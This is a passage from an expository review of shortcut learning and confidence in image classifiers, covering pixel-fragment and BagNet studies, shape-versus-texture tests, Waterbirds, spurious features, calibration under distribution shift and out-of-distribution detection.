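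The search uses the network's own confidence to decide which pixels to keep, which explains much of the agreement between fragment and whole picture. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks only on the fragments. These reached 95.0% accuracy on the fragments of test pictures, against 51% for networks trained on random fragments. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. They are probably at least partly right, but the positions of the remaining pixels may also reveal the label, because the search selected pixels that supported the first network's predicted class.

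On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average 9% of a picture's pixels to reach a confidence of 0.9, and those pixels tended to lie near the borders. In one picture of a pizza they were on the plate and the table, and in one picture of a traffic light they were in the sky.

A fragment can be sufficient for a confident label without being necessary. The same network might be just as confident with those pixels covered and the rest of the pizza in view. The fragments are also largely specific to the trained network. Carter and colleagues found that one 18-layer network labelled a set of fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design managed 25.8% on them. The human result doesn't show that the pixels lie outside the object, since people may be unable to recognise a cat from 50 isolated pixels of it, and the participants saw no training examples of such fragments.

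Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, avoided the search by building a network that can only use fragments. Their BagNet cuts the picture into small overlapping patches, computes features and class logits for each patch separately, and averages the logits:

$$z_c(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c^\top f(x_p)$$

where $x_p$ is one of the $P$ patches and any constant is left out. The arrangement of the patches has no effect on the result. In their example, five unconnected wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

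The correct class was among the BagNet's five largest logits for 87.6% of ImageNet test pictures with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture, and for 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels. Because the logit is an average over patches, Brendel and Bethge could trace it to individual ones. The patches that counted most for "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers in front of something green, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. But most of the evidence came from the objects themselves, and the BagNets largely ignored some backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer.

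Small patches therefore contain enough information to label most of ImageNet. It is less certain that ordinary networks use them in the same way. VGG-16, a widely used older network, produced logits that had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet, and its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when Brendel and Bethge scrambled the pictures into textures. Masking several parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart affected VGG-16 by nearly the sum of the effects of masking each part alone, and in a BagNet the two must be equal. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts, so they resemble BagNets less.

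### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to paint the texture of one image onto the contours of another. They made 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture came from different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shown that cat, a ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 0.64 to "Indian elephant". Either class counted as correct, and over the whole set 22.1% of the network's correct answers named the shape, compared with 95.9% of people's. The rest named the texture.

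They then trained the same kind of network on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. A network trained on both versions, and then again on ordinary ImageNet, reached 76.7% on those photographs. The preference for texture therefore depends heavily on the training pictures.

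Later work found several faults in the test. One is that style transfer covers the background with texture as well as the object, so the texture cue fills far more of the picture than the object does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background while leaving it on the object raised the measured preference for shape in ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did in the original test.

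The score also doesn't measure how often a network names either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. Convolutional networks had similarly low rates when any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes counted as an answer. They named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21% on average, and about three quarters of their answers matched neither.

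In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the tiles to disturb shape, smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture, or removed the colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Tiles shuffled, 3 × 3 | Tiles shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
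|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |

The table partly measures confidence, because a network's answer counted as correct only if its confidence was above 0.5, but Burgert and colleagues found nearly the same pattern without that condition. The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% after the finer shuffle. They conclude that such networks depend on local shape and that training can reduce this dependence, though some modern designs, such as EfficientNet, still have it.

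This contradicts the title of the earlier paper more than its data. Geirhos and colleagues allowed a texture to contain small shapes, such as the bottles in a picture of many bottles, so Burgert and colleagues count part of what they called texture as local shape. The result also fits the BagNet findings. A tile in the finer grid is about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts run through nearly all possible 33-pixel patches. But the cuts also create edges that no photograph contains, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. How the pictures were made seems to affect the 78% figure for texture too much for it to be taken literally. Across these tests, though, older networks get much of their evidence from small-scale structure, and people cope better when that structure is disturbed.

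### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests a shortcut that its makers put there on purpose. They pasted cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water, and a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the size of each group in the training set:

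| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these pictures. Overall accuracy can hide this reliance on the background. If a classifier gets 99% of the usual combinations of bird and background right and 75% of the unusual ones, its accuracy is 97.8% when 95% of the test pictures are usual, and 87% when half of them are. Researchers therefore report accuracy for each of the four groups and focus on the lowest.

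In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an accuracy of 93.6% overall and 74.9% in its worst group. When they removed the 240 unusual pictures from the training set, these figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. With two classes, 33.4% is worse than guessing, so the background usually influenced the prediction more than the bird did in that group. With the unusual pictures in the training set, the bird usually had more influence, though not reliably.

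Group accuracy counts labels only. A waterbird on land adds the same amount whether the classifier is right with a confidence of 0.51 or 0.99, so these figures do not show how confident the mistakes were. The test also finds only the shortcut its makers chose. A network with equal accuracy in all four groups might still rely on the texture of the feathers, or on one part of the bird. (Researchers also use Waterbirds to test novelty detection, which is a different task.)

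### A feeder without a hummingbird

Removing the object and keeping the shortcut tests confidence more directly. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for ImageNet in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. Bird feeders were plainly visible in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and parts of feeders appeared in another 15%. Four ImageNet classifiers assigned the label "hummingbird" to photographs of feeders with no bird of that kind in them. Neuhaus and colleagues call a shortcut harmful if it is enough to trigger the class without the object.

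To find such shortcuts, they split each class logit into parts. They multiplied each feature by its weight for the class and found the main directions in which these products varied across the training images of that class. The logit then becomes

$$z_c(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of direction $l$. For each direction they showed a person the training images with the largest contributions, along with an artificial image that the computer had optimised to increase the contribution. If both showed mainly something other than the class object, such as a feeder, the person marked the direction as a shortcut. Screening all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours, and after a second person had checked the results, 322 shortcuts in 233 classes remained.

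SpuFix, a repair based on the same sum, deletes the positive contribution of each known shortcut and needs no retraining. Suppose the constant for "hummingbird" is 8, and a photograph of an empty feeder adds 5 for the feeder and subtracts 4 for the missing bird, giving a logit of 9. If the only serious rival has a logit of 6, the confidence in "hummingbird" is 0.95. Deleting the 5 lowers the logit to 4 and the probability of "hummingbird" to 0.12, but the rival class now has a confidence of 0.88. If the list contains no class for feeders, the classifier is still confidently wrong, because removing a shortcut does not give it a way to reject the picture.

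These photographs show that the error occurs, but not how often. Neuhaus and colleagues used the contributions to choose photographs from the web, so the selection favours feeders that produce large logits. A few of the pictures contained objects of other ImageNet classes, such as bees on a feeder. Labelling the bees "hummingbird" is a different error from giving a confident label to an empty feeder.

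### New hospitals and new camera sites

Outside the laboratory, people tend to discover shortcuts when a classifier is used in a new setting. Zech and colleagues (2018) studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and generalised badly from one hospital to another. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to identify the hospital. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe the cue as markers in the images that differed between hospitals, as did the rate of pneumonia.

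Such a marker can look useful when X-rays from different hospitals are pooled. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of 100 X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, and 5 of 100 from another. A program scores every X-ray from the first hospital as 1 and every X-ray from the second as 0, using no information about the lungs. On the pooled X-rays, its AUROC for separating pneumonia from healthy cases is 0.75, with ties counting half. Within either hospital, or at a third with its own markers, the AUROC is 0.5.

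DeGrave and colleagues (2021) reported that networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays failed in a similar way, performing worse at new hospitals. Beery and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in classifiers for photos from camera traps, which photograph passing animals from a fixed position. The background hardly changes at a given site, so a network can learn which animals usually appear against which background. Classifiers that worked well at the training sites did much worse at new ones.

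A classifier may perform worse at a new hospital or camera site for several reasons. A new hospital has different machines, different patients and perhaps different diagnostic habits, and a new camera site has different light and angles. Field cases show that the problem has consequences, but attributing it to a particular cue requires a test that changes only that cue.

### Is a predictive cue a mistake?

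All of these experiments treat some cues as the wrong ones. But a cue that predicts the label is arguably evidence, however odd it looks. Carter and colleagues accept much of this objection, since they describe their fragments as valid patterns that carry over from the training images to the test images. Neuhaus and colleagues also note that people use context to become more certain.

The Waterbirds counts support the objection well. Of the training pictures with a water background, 85% show waterbirds. If fog hides the bird completely, a classifier that outputs 0.85 for "waterbird" is perfectly calibrated on such pictures, provided the mix stays the same. A classifier that ignored the water would have to rely on the overall share of waterbirds, 23%, and would be less accurate.

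The objection is correct about performance on the training distribution, which is all that matters for some purposes. For example, a program that only sorts the archive of one camera trap can use the trees as evidence. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists had placed in the picture when they already suspected cancer. The ruler is good evidence of cancer in those records, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know whether to see a dermatologist, because no dermatologist has examined the patient and placed a ruler yet.

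Relying on a cue is therefore an error only relative to a task, and we cannot tell from the labels alone whether the task is to recognise "waterbird" or "bird with water behind it". Still, anyone who reads a confidence of 0.95 as "there is a hummingbird in this picture" has assumed that the task is to recognise the object. That reading is false when the picture shows an empty feeder, however well feeders predicted hummingbirds during training. The objection is also weaker than it seems for the pixel fragments, because two networks with the same design and accuracy depended on different pixels. If one set of pixels had clearly been the best evidence, we would expect more overlap.

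### Why training favours easy cues

Networks often learn the easiest predictive cue first. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, studied this with coloured digits. The task was to separate digits below five from the others, and the colour usually predicted the answer. The network learned to use the colour almost immediately and the digits only later. Adding random noise to the pictures increased its reliance on colour, and using smaller batches, which make each training step more random, reduced it.

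The paper proves that a network learns features earlier when they account for more of the variation in its response to the training data, which gives a large and uniform cue such as colour an advantage. It also derives the effect of batch size, under strong assumptions: each picture has exactly one core feature and one shortcut, separate parts of the network handle the two, and the loss is squared error instead of cross-entropy. The proof offers a possible mechanism for the experimental result, but it may not describe a large ImageNet network.

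The cross-entropy loss suggests what happens after the network has found the easy cue. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit gap has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. A picture that the network already labels with high confidence contributes almost nothing to further training. Suppose that a network for Waterbirds has learned only the background, with a gap of 4 towards the usual bird:

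| Training pictures | Number | Probability of correct class | Slope per picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 4,555 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 82 |
| Unusual background | 240 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 236 |

The 240 exceptions now have more influence than all the other pictures together. This should push the network towards using the shape of the bird, and the 74.9% in the worst group suggests that it does to some extent. But a large network can also memorise 240 pictures. Delzer and Bender point out that such a small group is easy to overfit, in which case the network keeps using the shortcut. Without the exceptions, only the 82 remains. It shrinks as the gap widens, and using the background to widen the gap reduces it just as well as using the bird.

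A classifier can also rely on one core feature and neglect the others. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that recognise a swan by one part, such as the head, and change their answer when that part is hidden, even though the neck and wings are still visible. The head is a core feature rather than a shortcut, but once a classifier can label the training images from the head alone, learning the other parts does little to reduce the loss.

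### Where in the network shortcuts arise

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, asked which layers are responsible for a network's use of shortcuts. They made two versions of each dataset, a clean one in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label and a skewed one in which it nearly always does. The shortcuts were a faint digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, the background in Waterbirds, and the link between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces. They divided each of four network designs into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean data and others on skewed data, side by side. They ran all tests on clean pictures.

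An 18-layer ResNet trained entirely on clean Waterbirds pictures had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 18.2% for one trained entirely on skewed pictures. Training the first five blocks on clean pictures and only the last layer on skewed ones removed almost all of this 16.1-point difference. Training the first five blocks on skewed pictures and only the last layer on clean ones removed 67% of it, leaving an error rate of about 7%.

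So in this case the last layer hardly learns the shortcut unless the features already encode it. After skewed training, the features still contain much of the information about the bird, and a last layer trained on clean data can use it. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that, in general, earlier blocks mostly encode the shortcut and later ones mostly "forget" core features. The last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting in the networks they fine-tuned on the most skewed data.

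The effect could not be traced to any single block, and its location varied. The networks encoded the corner digit earlier than the link between gender and hair colour. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that a repair aimed at particular layers has to suit both the dataset and the architecture. Their networks started from ImageNet weights, which may contain their own shortcuts, and the researchers controlled the skew far more tightly than is possible with any real collection of photographs.

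### What a saliency map can show

A saliency map colours the parts of a picture according to how much they seem to have influenced the output. Many methods compute it from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes in each pixel or feature. If the map for a waterbird highlights the water, the classifier may be relying on the background as a shortcut.

However, the map may misrepresent the network. Chen and colleagues describe gradient-based explanations as only weakly faithful, and note that saliency maps can fail basic sanity checks or change when the picture changes slightly. Brendel and Bethge masked the parts of a picture that various maps marked as important and measured how far the probability of the leading class fell in ordinary networks. Maps from a BagNet, a different network, identified the influential parts better than several popular methods that had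 full access to the network being tested.

Even an accurate map shows only where the network's evidence is. A bright patch on a cat's flank could mean that the outline, the fur or the colour mattered, so it cannot settle the dispute over shape and texture. Carter and colleagues also warn that if a network relies on scattered pixels, an accurate map should look like nonsense, and a method that favours tidy, object-shaped regions will mislead its users.

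Maps can usefully suggest which cue to test. Neuhaus and colleagues used them this way, as one of several aids for the person who screened the classes, then looked for real photographs of the feeder without a bird. A changed output on such photographs is much better evidence than a bright region on a map.

### How well repairs hold up

Most repairs need training pictures that break the shortcut. Group DRO, for example, trains the network to reduce its loss on the group where that loss is highest. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Roder and Schweighofer tested both methods on Waterbirds, along with one by Chang and colleagues that uses the known outline of each bird to replace backgrounds and birds. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

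| Training | With the 240 exceptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |

DFR's success in the first column agrees with the layer study, since much of the information about the bird survives in the features. Its collapse in the second column shows how much it depends on the exceptions. Roder and Schweighofer's own method creates artificial exceptions by pasting each bird onto other backgrounds, using a second network that needs only 287 hand-marked pictures to separate birds from backgrounds. Without any real exceptions, the method reached about 92% in the worst group. It works because the researchers knew that the shortcut was in the background, and it would not remove a shortcut on the object itself.

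Chen and colleagues make fewer assumptions about the cue. They hide the regions that a network depends on most and train it to give the same label from what remains. They report that this raised one network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 5.7%. The method addresses the swan with the hidden head, but a network that learns to use more cues could also learn to use more shortcuts.

Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study compared five repairs under harsher conditions, with little data and a shortcut that nearly always matches the label. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than Group DRO and DFR. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered pictures to the training set to break the link between shortcut and label, was the most consistent. Bender is also the lead author of the paper that proposed this method, so a comparison by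 an independent group would be stronger evidence.

But they also found that many repairs require someone to record which pictures contain the shortcut, and doing this by hand is often infeasible. An automatic alternative, which clusters saliency maps to find groups of pictures that the network treats alike, worked poorly on complex cues and very small groups.

The shortage of exceptions also affects the choice between repaired networks. Delzer and Bender chose settings using held-out pictures that still contained the shortcut, as would a hospital with one source of data, and found the choice unreliable. A held-out set of 400 pictures with the same proportions as Waterbirds would contain about five waterbirds on land. Classifying one more of them correctly would raise accuracy on that group by 20 percentage points, so a useless repair could easily look like a good one.

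## Does confidence stay reliable when a known object looks different?

A classifier that relies on the object itself can still fail when the object looks unfamiliar. A cat's ears are a core feature, but a network that learned them from photographs may not respond to ears drawn in charcoal. Researchers test for this with unusual images of the training classes. Each image still has a correct label among those classes, so researchers can check whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

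### Six ways to make ImageNet look unfamiliar

Six test sets for ImageNet classifiers are in common use:

| Test set | What changes |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Image quality: a program adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, at five strengths each |
| ImageNet-R | Style: 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Colour and texture: about 50,000 black-and-white sketches |
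| ImageNet-A | Difficulty: unaltered photographs that an older network labelled wrongly |
| ImageNetV2 | The sample: new photographs, collected by nearly the same procedure as the original test set |
| ObjectNet | Viewpoint, rotation and background: everyday objects photographed in unusual positions |

Each ImageNet-C image can be compared with the original photograph, so the cause of a new mistake is clear, though computer-generated fog is not quite like real fog. ImageNet-R images often differ from photographs in shape as well as style. A cartoon dog, for example, has a dog's parts in the wrong proportions. The photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, so that model's low accuracy on them is largely a result of the selection.

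Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, pooled ordinary ImageNet test photographs with images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.2% of the ordinary photographs and 54.4% of the pool. About 50,000 of the 95,000 pooled images came from the three shifted datasets, so the network's accuracy on those alone must have been about 35%. This is low by current standards because the network had trained only on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues note that models with much broader pre-training do significantly better on such images.

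### Does ordinary accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared accuracy on ordinary and shifted images across more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. For many shifts, the two accuracies lay almost exactly on a line once they had rescaled both axes:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{shifted}}) = \alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{ID}}) + \beta$$

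Here $a$ is accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the shift. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is −0.4, a classifier with 84% accuracy on ordinary images drops to 72% on shifted ones, while a classifier with 98% drops only to about 95%.

For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. Changing the size of the network, the length of training or the amount of data usually moved a model along the line. The relation also held for satellite images from later years, but it was weaker for images of animals at new camera-trap sites.

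The relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on changed images had clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the relation. At the camera-trap sites, networks pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, so two models with equal ordinary accuracy could differ predictably at new sites.

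The slope can even be negative, meaning that models with higher accuracy on ordinary images do worse under shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to cause this. Suppose some training cats are labeled "dog". A network can fit those mistakes by using irrelevant details of the pictures, while losing little accuracy on ordinary images. If the shift then changes those details, the network's labels change too. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error for linear classifiers, and report that shortcuts can produce the same effect by crowding out core features.

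The line therefore holds on many benchmarks but may not hold for data from a new hospital. It also describes averages over whole test sets, so it doesn't help determine whether the label on a particular drawing is right.

### Confidence falls too slowly

Confidence could help in that way if it fell as fast as accuracy. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it does, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. As the corruption grew stronger, accuracy fell and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose.

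Some invented numbers show how this can happen even though confidence is also falling:

| Test photographs | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% | 0.90 | 0 points |
| Slightly blurred | 70% | 0.85 | 15 points |
| Heavily blurred | 40% | 0.75 | 35 points |

A higher temperature could lower the average confidence on the heavily blurred photographs to 0.40, but it would also make the classifier underconfident on the sharp ones. Finding that temperature would also require labeled blurred photographs. Ovadia and colleagues fitted the temperature on ordinary held-out images, as is usual, and found that it kept the ECE low under slight corruption but not under strong corruption. The newer networks in the 2026 study of brain scans had the same weakness.

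Confidence stayed most reliable in ensembles, which train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. If one network labels a blurred cat "cat" and another labels it "dog", each with a confidence of 0.9, the average for each label is close to 0.5. Five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. The benefit did not seem to come from size alone, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. But networks trained on the same pictures can learn the same shortcut, and then their agreement would keep the confidence high.

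These results predate the underconfident networks that Hekler and colleagues described. One of them, ConvNeXt, has an accuracy of 86% but an average confidence of about 77%. If a shift lowered its accuracy to 77% and left its confidence unchanged, the two would match by coincidence. A low calibration error on one shifted set is therefore weak evidence that confidence responds to the shift. A better test is whether accuracy and confidence fall together as the same change gets stronger.

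### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labeling shifted images is often expensive, so it would be useful to estimate accuracy from the confidences alone. The simplest estimate is the average confidence, which is correct if the classifier is calibrated on the new images. For the heavily blurred photographs above, this estimate would be 75%, but the accuracy is 40%.

Average thresholded confidence predicts a classifier's accuracy on new images from the share of its confidences that exceed a threshold, and the confidences don't need to be calibrated. If the classifier is right on 90% of its ordinary held-out images, the method finds the threshold that 90% of their confidences exceed, say 0.7. If only 60% of the confidences on a new set exceed 0.7, it predicts an accuracy of 60%. The prediction is good when confidences below the threshold become more common at the same rate as mistakes.

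Shortcuts can break the link between confidence and accuracy. A Waterbirds classifier that relies on the background may be as confident about a waterbird on land as about a landbird on land. On a test set containing only unusual combinations of bird and background, its accuracy could fall sharply while the share of high-confidence predictions stayed at 90%, and the method would still predict 90% accuracy.

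No formula for combining the confidences can estimate accuracy correctly in every case. Suppose every training bird is on its usual background and every new bird is on the wrong one. The training labels fit the rule "name the bird" and the rule "name the background" equally well. A network that uses the background has an accuracy of 0% on the new pictures under the first rule and 100% under the second. The training data, the new pictures and the confidences are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both. To distinguish the cases, a method needs some labels for the new pictures or an assumption about what has changed.

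### Should a detector flag a drawing of a cat?

So far, a confident and correct label for the charcoal drawing of the tabby has counted as a success, but some researchers who build detectors want them to flag the drawing. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag appearance shifts because these can make a network's outputs unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise counts ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution, so its detector scores well if it separates them from ordinary photographs.

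*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, lists viewpoint, image quality, scanning protocol and patient group among the things that can change without changing the diagnosis. A hospital that identifies scans with such changes can add them to the training data and improve the classifier.

The two aims conflict if the same features have to serve both. Let $x$ be a photograph of a cat and $x'$ a drawing of the same cat. A perfectly robust network would have $f(x') = f(x)$. Every score computed from these features would be the same for both pictures, so over many such pairs the AUROC for separating drawings from photographs would be 0.5. More generally, the better a network ignores style, the less its features can reveal about it. Li and colleagues make the related point that convolutional networks and data augmentation aim to keep predictions stable when the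 appearance changes, so using those predictions to detect the change works against the design.

But a system can have more than one output. The early layers of a network may still contain information about style that the later layers have discarded. A hospital program could label a scan "pneumonia" and separately warn that the scanner is unfamiliar. The conflict is unavoidable when a single threshold decides whether the picture gets a label.

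### The cost of outlier exposure

Outlier exposure is a common way to improve novelty detection, and it can make this conflict worse. The network trains on its usual labelled images together with a second set that contains none of the known classes. On the second set, the target is equal probability for every class:

$$L = \ell_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(f(x'), u)$$

In this formula, $f$ is the whole network, $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $x'$ is an outlier and $u$ is the uniform target. With ten classes, the outlier term is lowest, at about 2.30, when the network gives every class a probability of 0.1. If it gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, the term is 4.15, so training reduces that confidence.

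Li and colleagues compared outlier exposure with ordinary training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and three runs of each kind. Their outliers were small photographs from 597 ImageNet classes unrelated to those of CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure improved detection of most sets of new classes, but not of MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers. They then tested recognition on CIFAR-10-C and on photographs of the same classes from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10. On these shifted images, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10%.

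They attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain over a large set of inputs. That is plausible because when all the logits are nearly equal, a small disturbance can change which one is largest. The choice of outliers may also have contributed. As Miller and colleagues note, CINIC-10 takes its pictures from ImageNet, and so did the outlier set, so the network may have learned to be uncertain about anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph. That overlap would not explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of altered CIFAR-10 pictures.

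The effect on ordinary pictures is less certain. Li and colleagues report significant harm, but Zhang and colleagues, whose code they adapted, measured a drop in accuracy from only 95.1% to 94.6% with the same kind of network and outliers. If the smaller drop is typical, someone who checks only ordinary test accuracy could miss most of the harm. The 10% figure comes from an experiment with one small network and one set of outliers, so it is not a general estimate.

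Other ways to improve detection seem to avoid this trade-off. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested several methods that adjust a trained network's activations before computing the familiarity score. On average, these methods barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

Training can also improve robust recognition and novelty detection together. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of altered versions of each photograph, keeping the original label. In the ResNet-50 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, it raised accuracy on the pool of ordinary and shifted images from 54.4% to 57.5%. On ordinary photographs, with confidence as the score, it raised the AUROC for separating known classes from similar new ones from 0.760 to 0.775. Both gains are small. AugMix teaches the network which changes to ignore, whereas outlier exposure can teach it to be uncertain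 about anything outside a narrow range of appearances.

### Counting changed objects as familiar

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) propose that a detector should handle the disputed cases by treating known classes in new forms as familiar and rejecting only new classes. Under this rule, it should accept the charcoal drawing of a tabby as a cat but reject a photograph of a fox, because foxes are a new class.

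Their simplest test shows how much this rule affects the results. They trained a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and gave it letters as new objects. Confidence separated the digits from the letters with an AUROC of 0.89. When they also counted house numbers and digits from another handwriting collection as familiar, the AUROC fell to 0.33, which means the letters usually got higher confidence than the familiar images.

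Their remedy, SEM, tries to remove style from the score. It estimates how probable the features of the last layers are under the training data, and separately how probable the style is, using simple statistics from the first layer. It then subtracts one log-probability from the other:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

where $x$ here stands for the late features and $x_n$ for the style statistics. Some invented values show the effect:

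| Picture | $\log p(x)$ | $\log p(x_n)$ | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3 | −10 | −2 | −8 |
| House number 3 | −30 | −22 | −8 |
| Letter A in a similar style | −20 | −2 | −18 |

The letter looks more familiar than the house number before the subtraction, which puts both digits' scores above the letter's. In the real test, the AUROC for the letters rose to 0.97. The gain was much smaller for photographs of objects. On the new classes most like the known ones, SEM reached 0.76, compared with 0.72 for confidence. The subtraction assumes that style and content are independent. This suits isolated digits better than photographs, where ships, for example, usually appear with water.

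A chest X-ray test gave similarly mixed results. After training on X-rays from one region of Spain, SEM separated CT scans from familiar X-rays almost perfectly, even when X-rays from other sources counted as familiar. But its AUROC for CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles was only 0.53.

The rule also makes ImageNet tests much harder. In the pool that Zhang and colleagues assembled, confidence separated familiar images from similar new classes with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.76 when the familiar images were all ordinary photographs. The pooled figure is an average weighted by the number of familiar images of each kind, so the AUROC for the shifted images alone must have been about 0.47. At that level, a distorted or redrawn object from a known class was slightly more likely than not to get lower confidence than an object from a similar new class.

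Zhang and colleagues consider such rejections harmful, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown, and because a system often withholds its label when it flags an image. But the same ResNet-50 labelled only about 35% of the shifted images correctly, so accepting them all, as the full-spectrum rule requires, would produce wrong labels for nearly two thirds of them. For that network, low confidence on a cartoon is often a useful warning. A rival standard, failure detection, credits a detector for rejecting images that the classifier mislabels. The ImageNet-OOD study by Yang and colleagues reports that no modern detector has done better than plain confidence by that standard. The full-spectrum rule makes more sense as classifiers label shifted images more accurately.

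The usual full-spectrum test also has a design flaw. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that the test changes the appearance of known classes without controlling the appearance of new ones. The paper's replacement, ImageNet-FS-X, divides the classes in each image collection into known and new, so a detector must separate, for instance, renditions of known objects from renditions of new objects. Because both groups have the same style, the detector cannot use style to tell them apart.

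*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a harder test, in which the known images come from 314 classes in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A and the new images come from the other 686 classes of the original ImageNet. The known objects look strange and the new ones look ordinary, so a detector that reacted only to appearance would tend to rate the known objects as more novel than the new ones.

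Results outside ImageNet are similar. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025), a benchmark of satellite and aerial images with 94 known classes, found that existing detectors often rejected known classes when the type of image changed. No method it tested performed well in every setting.

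## Why are some unknown objects classified with high confidence?

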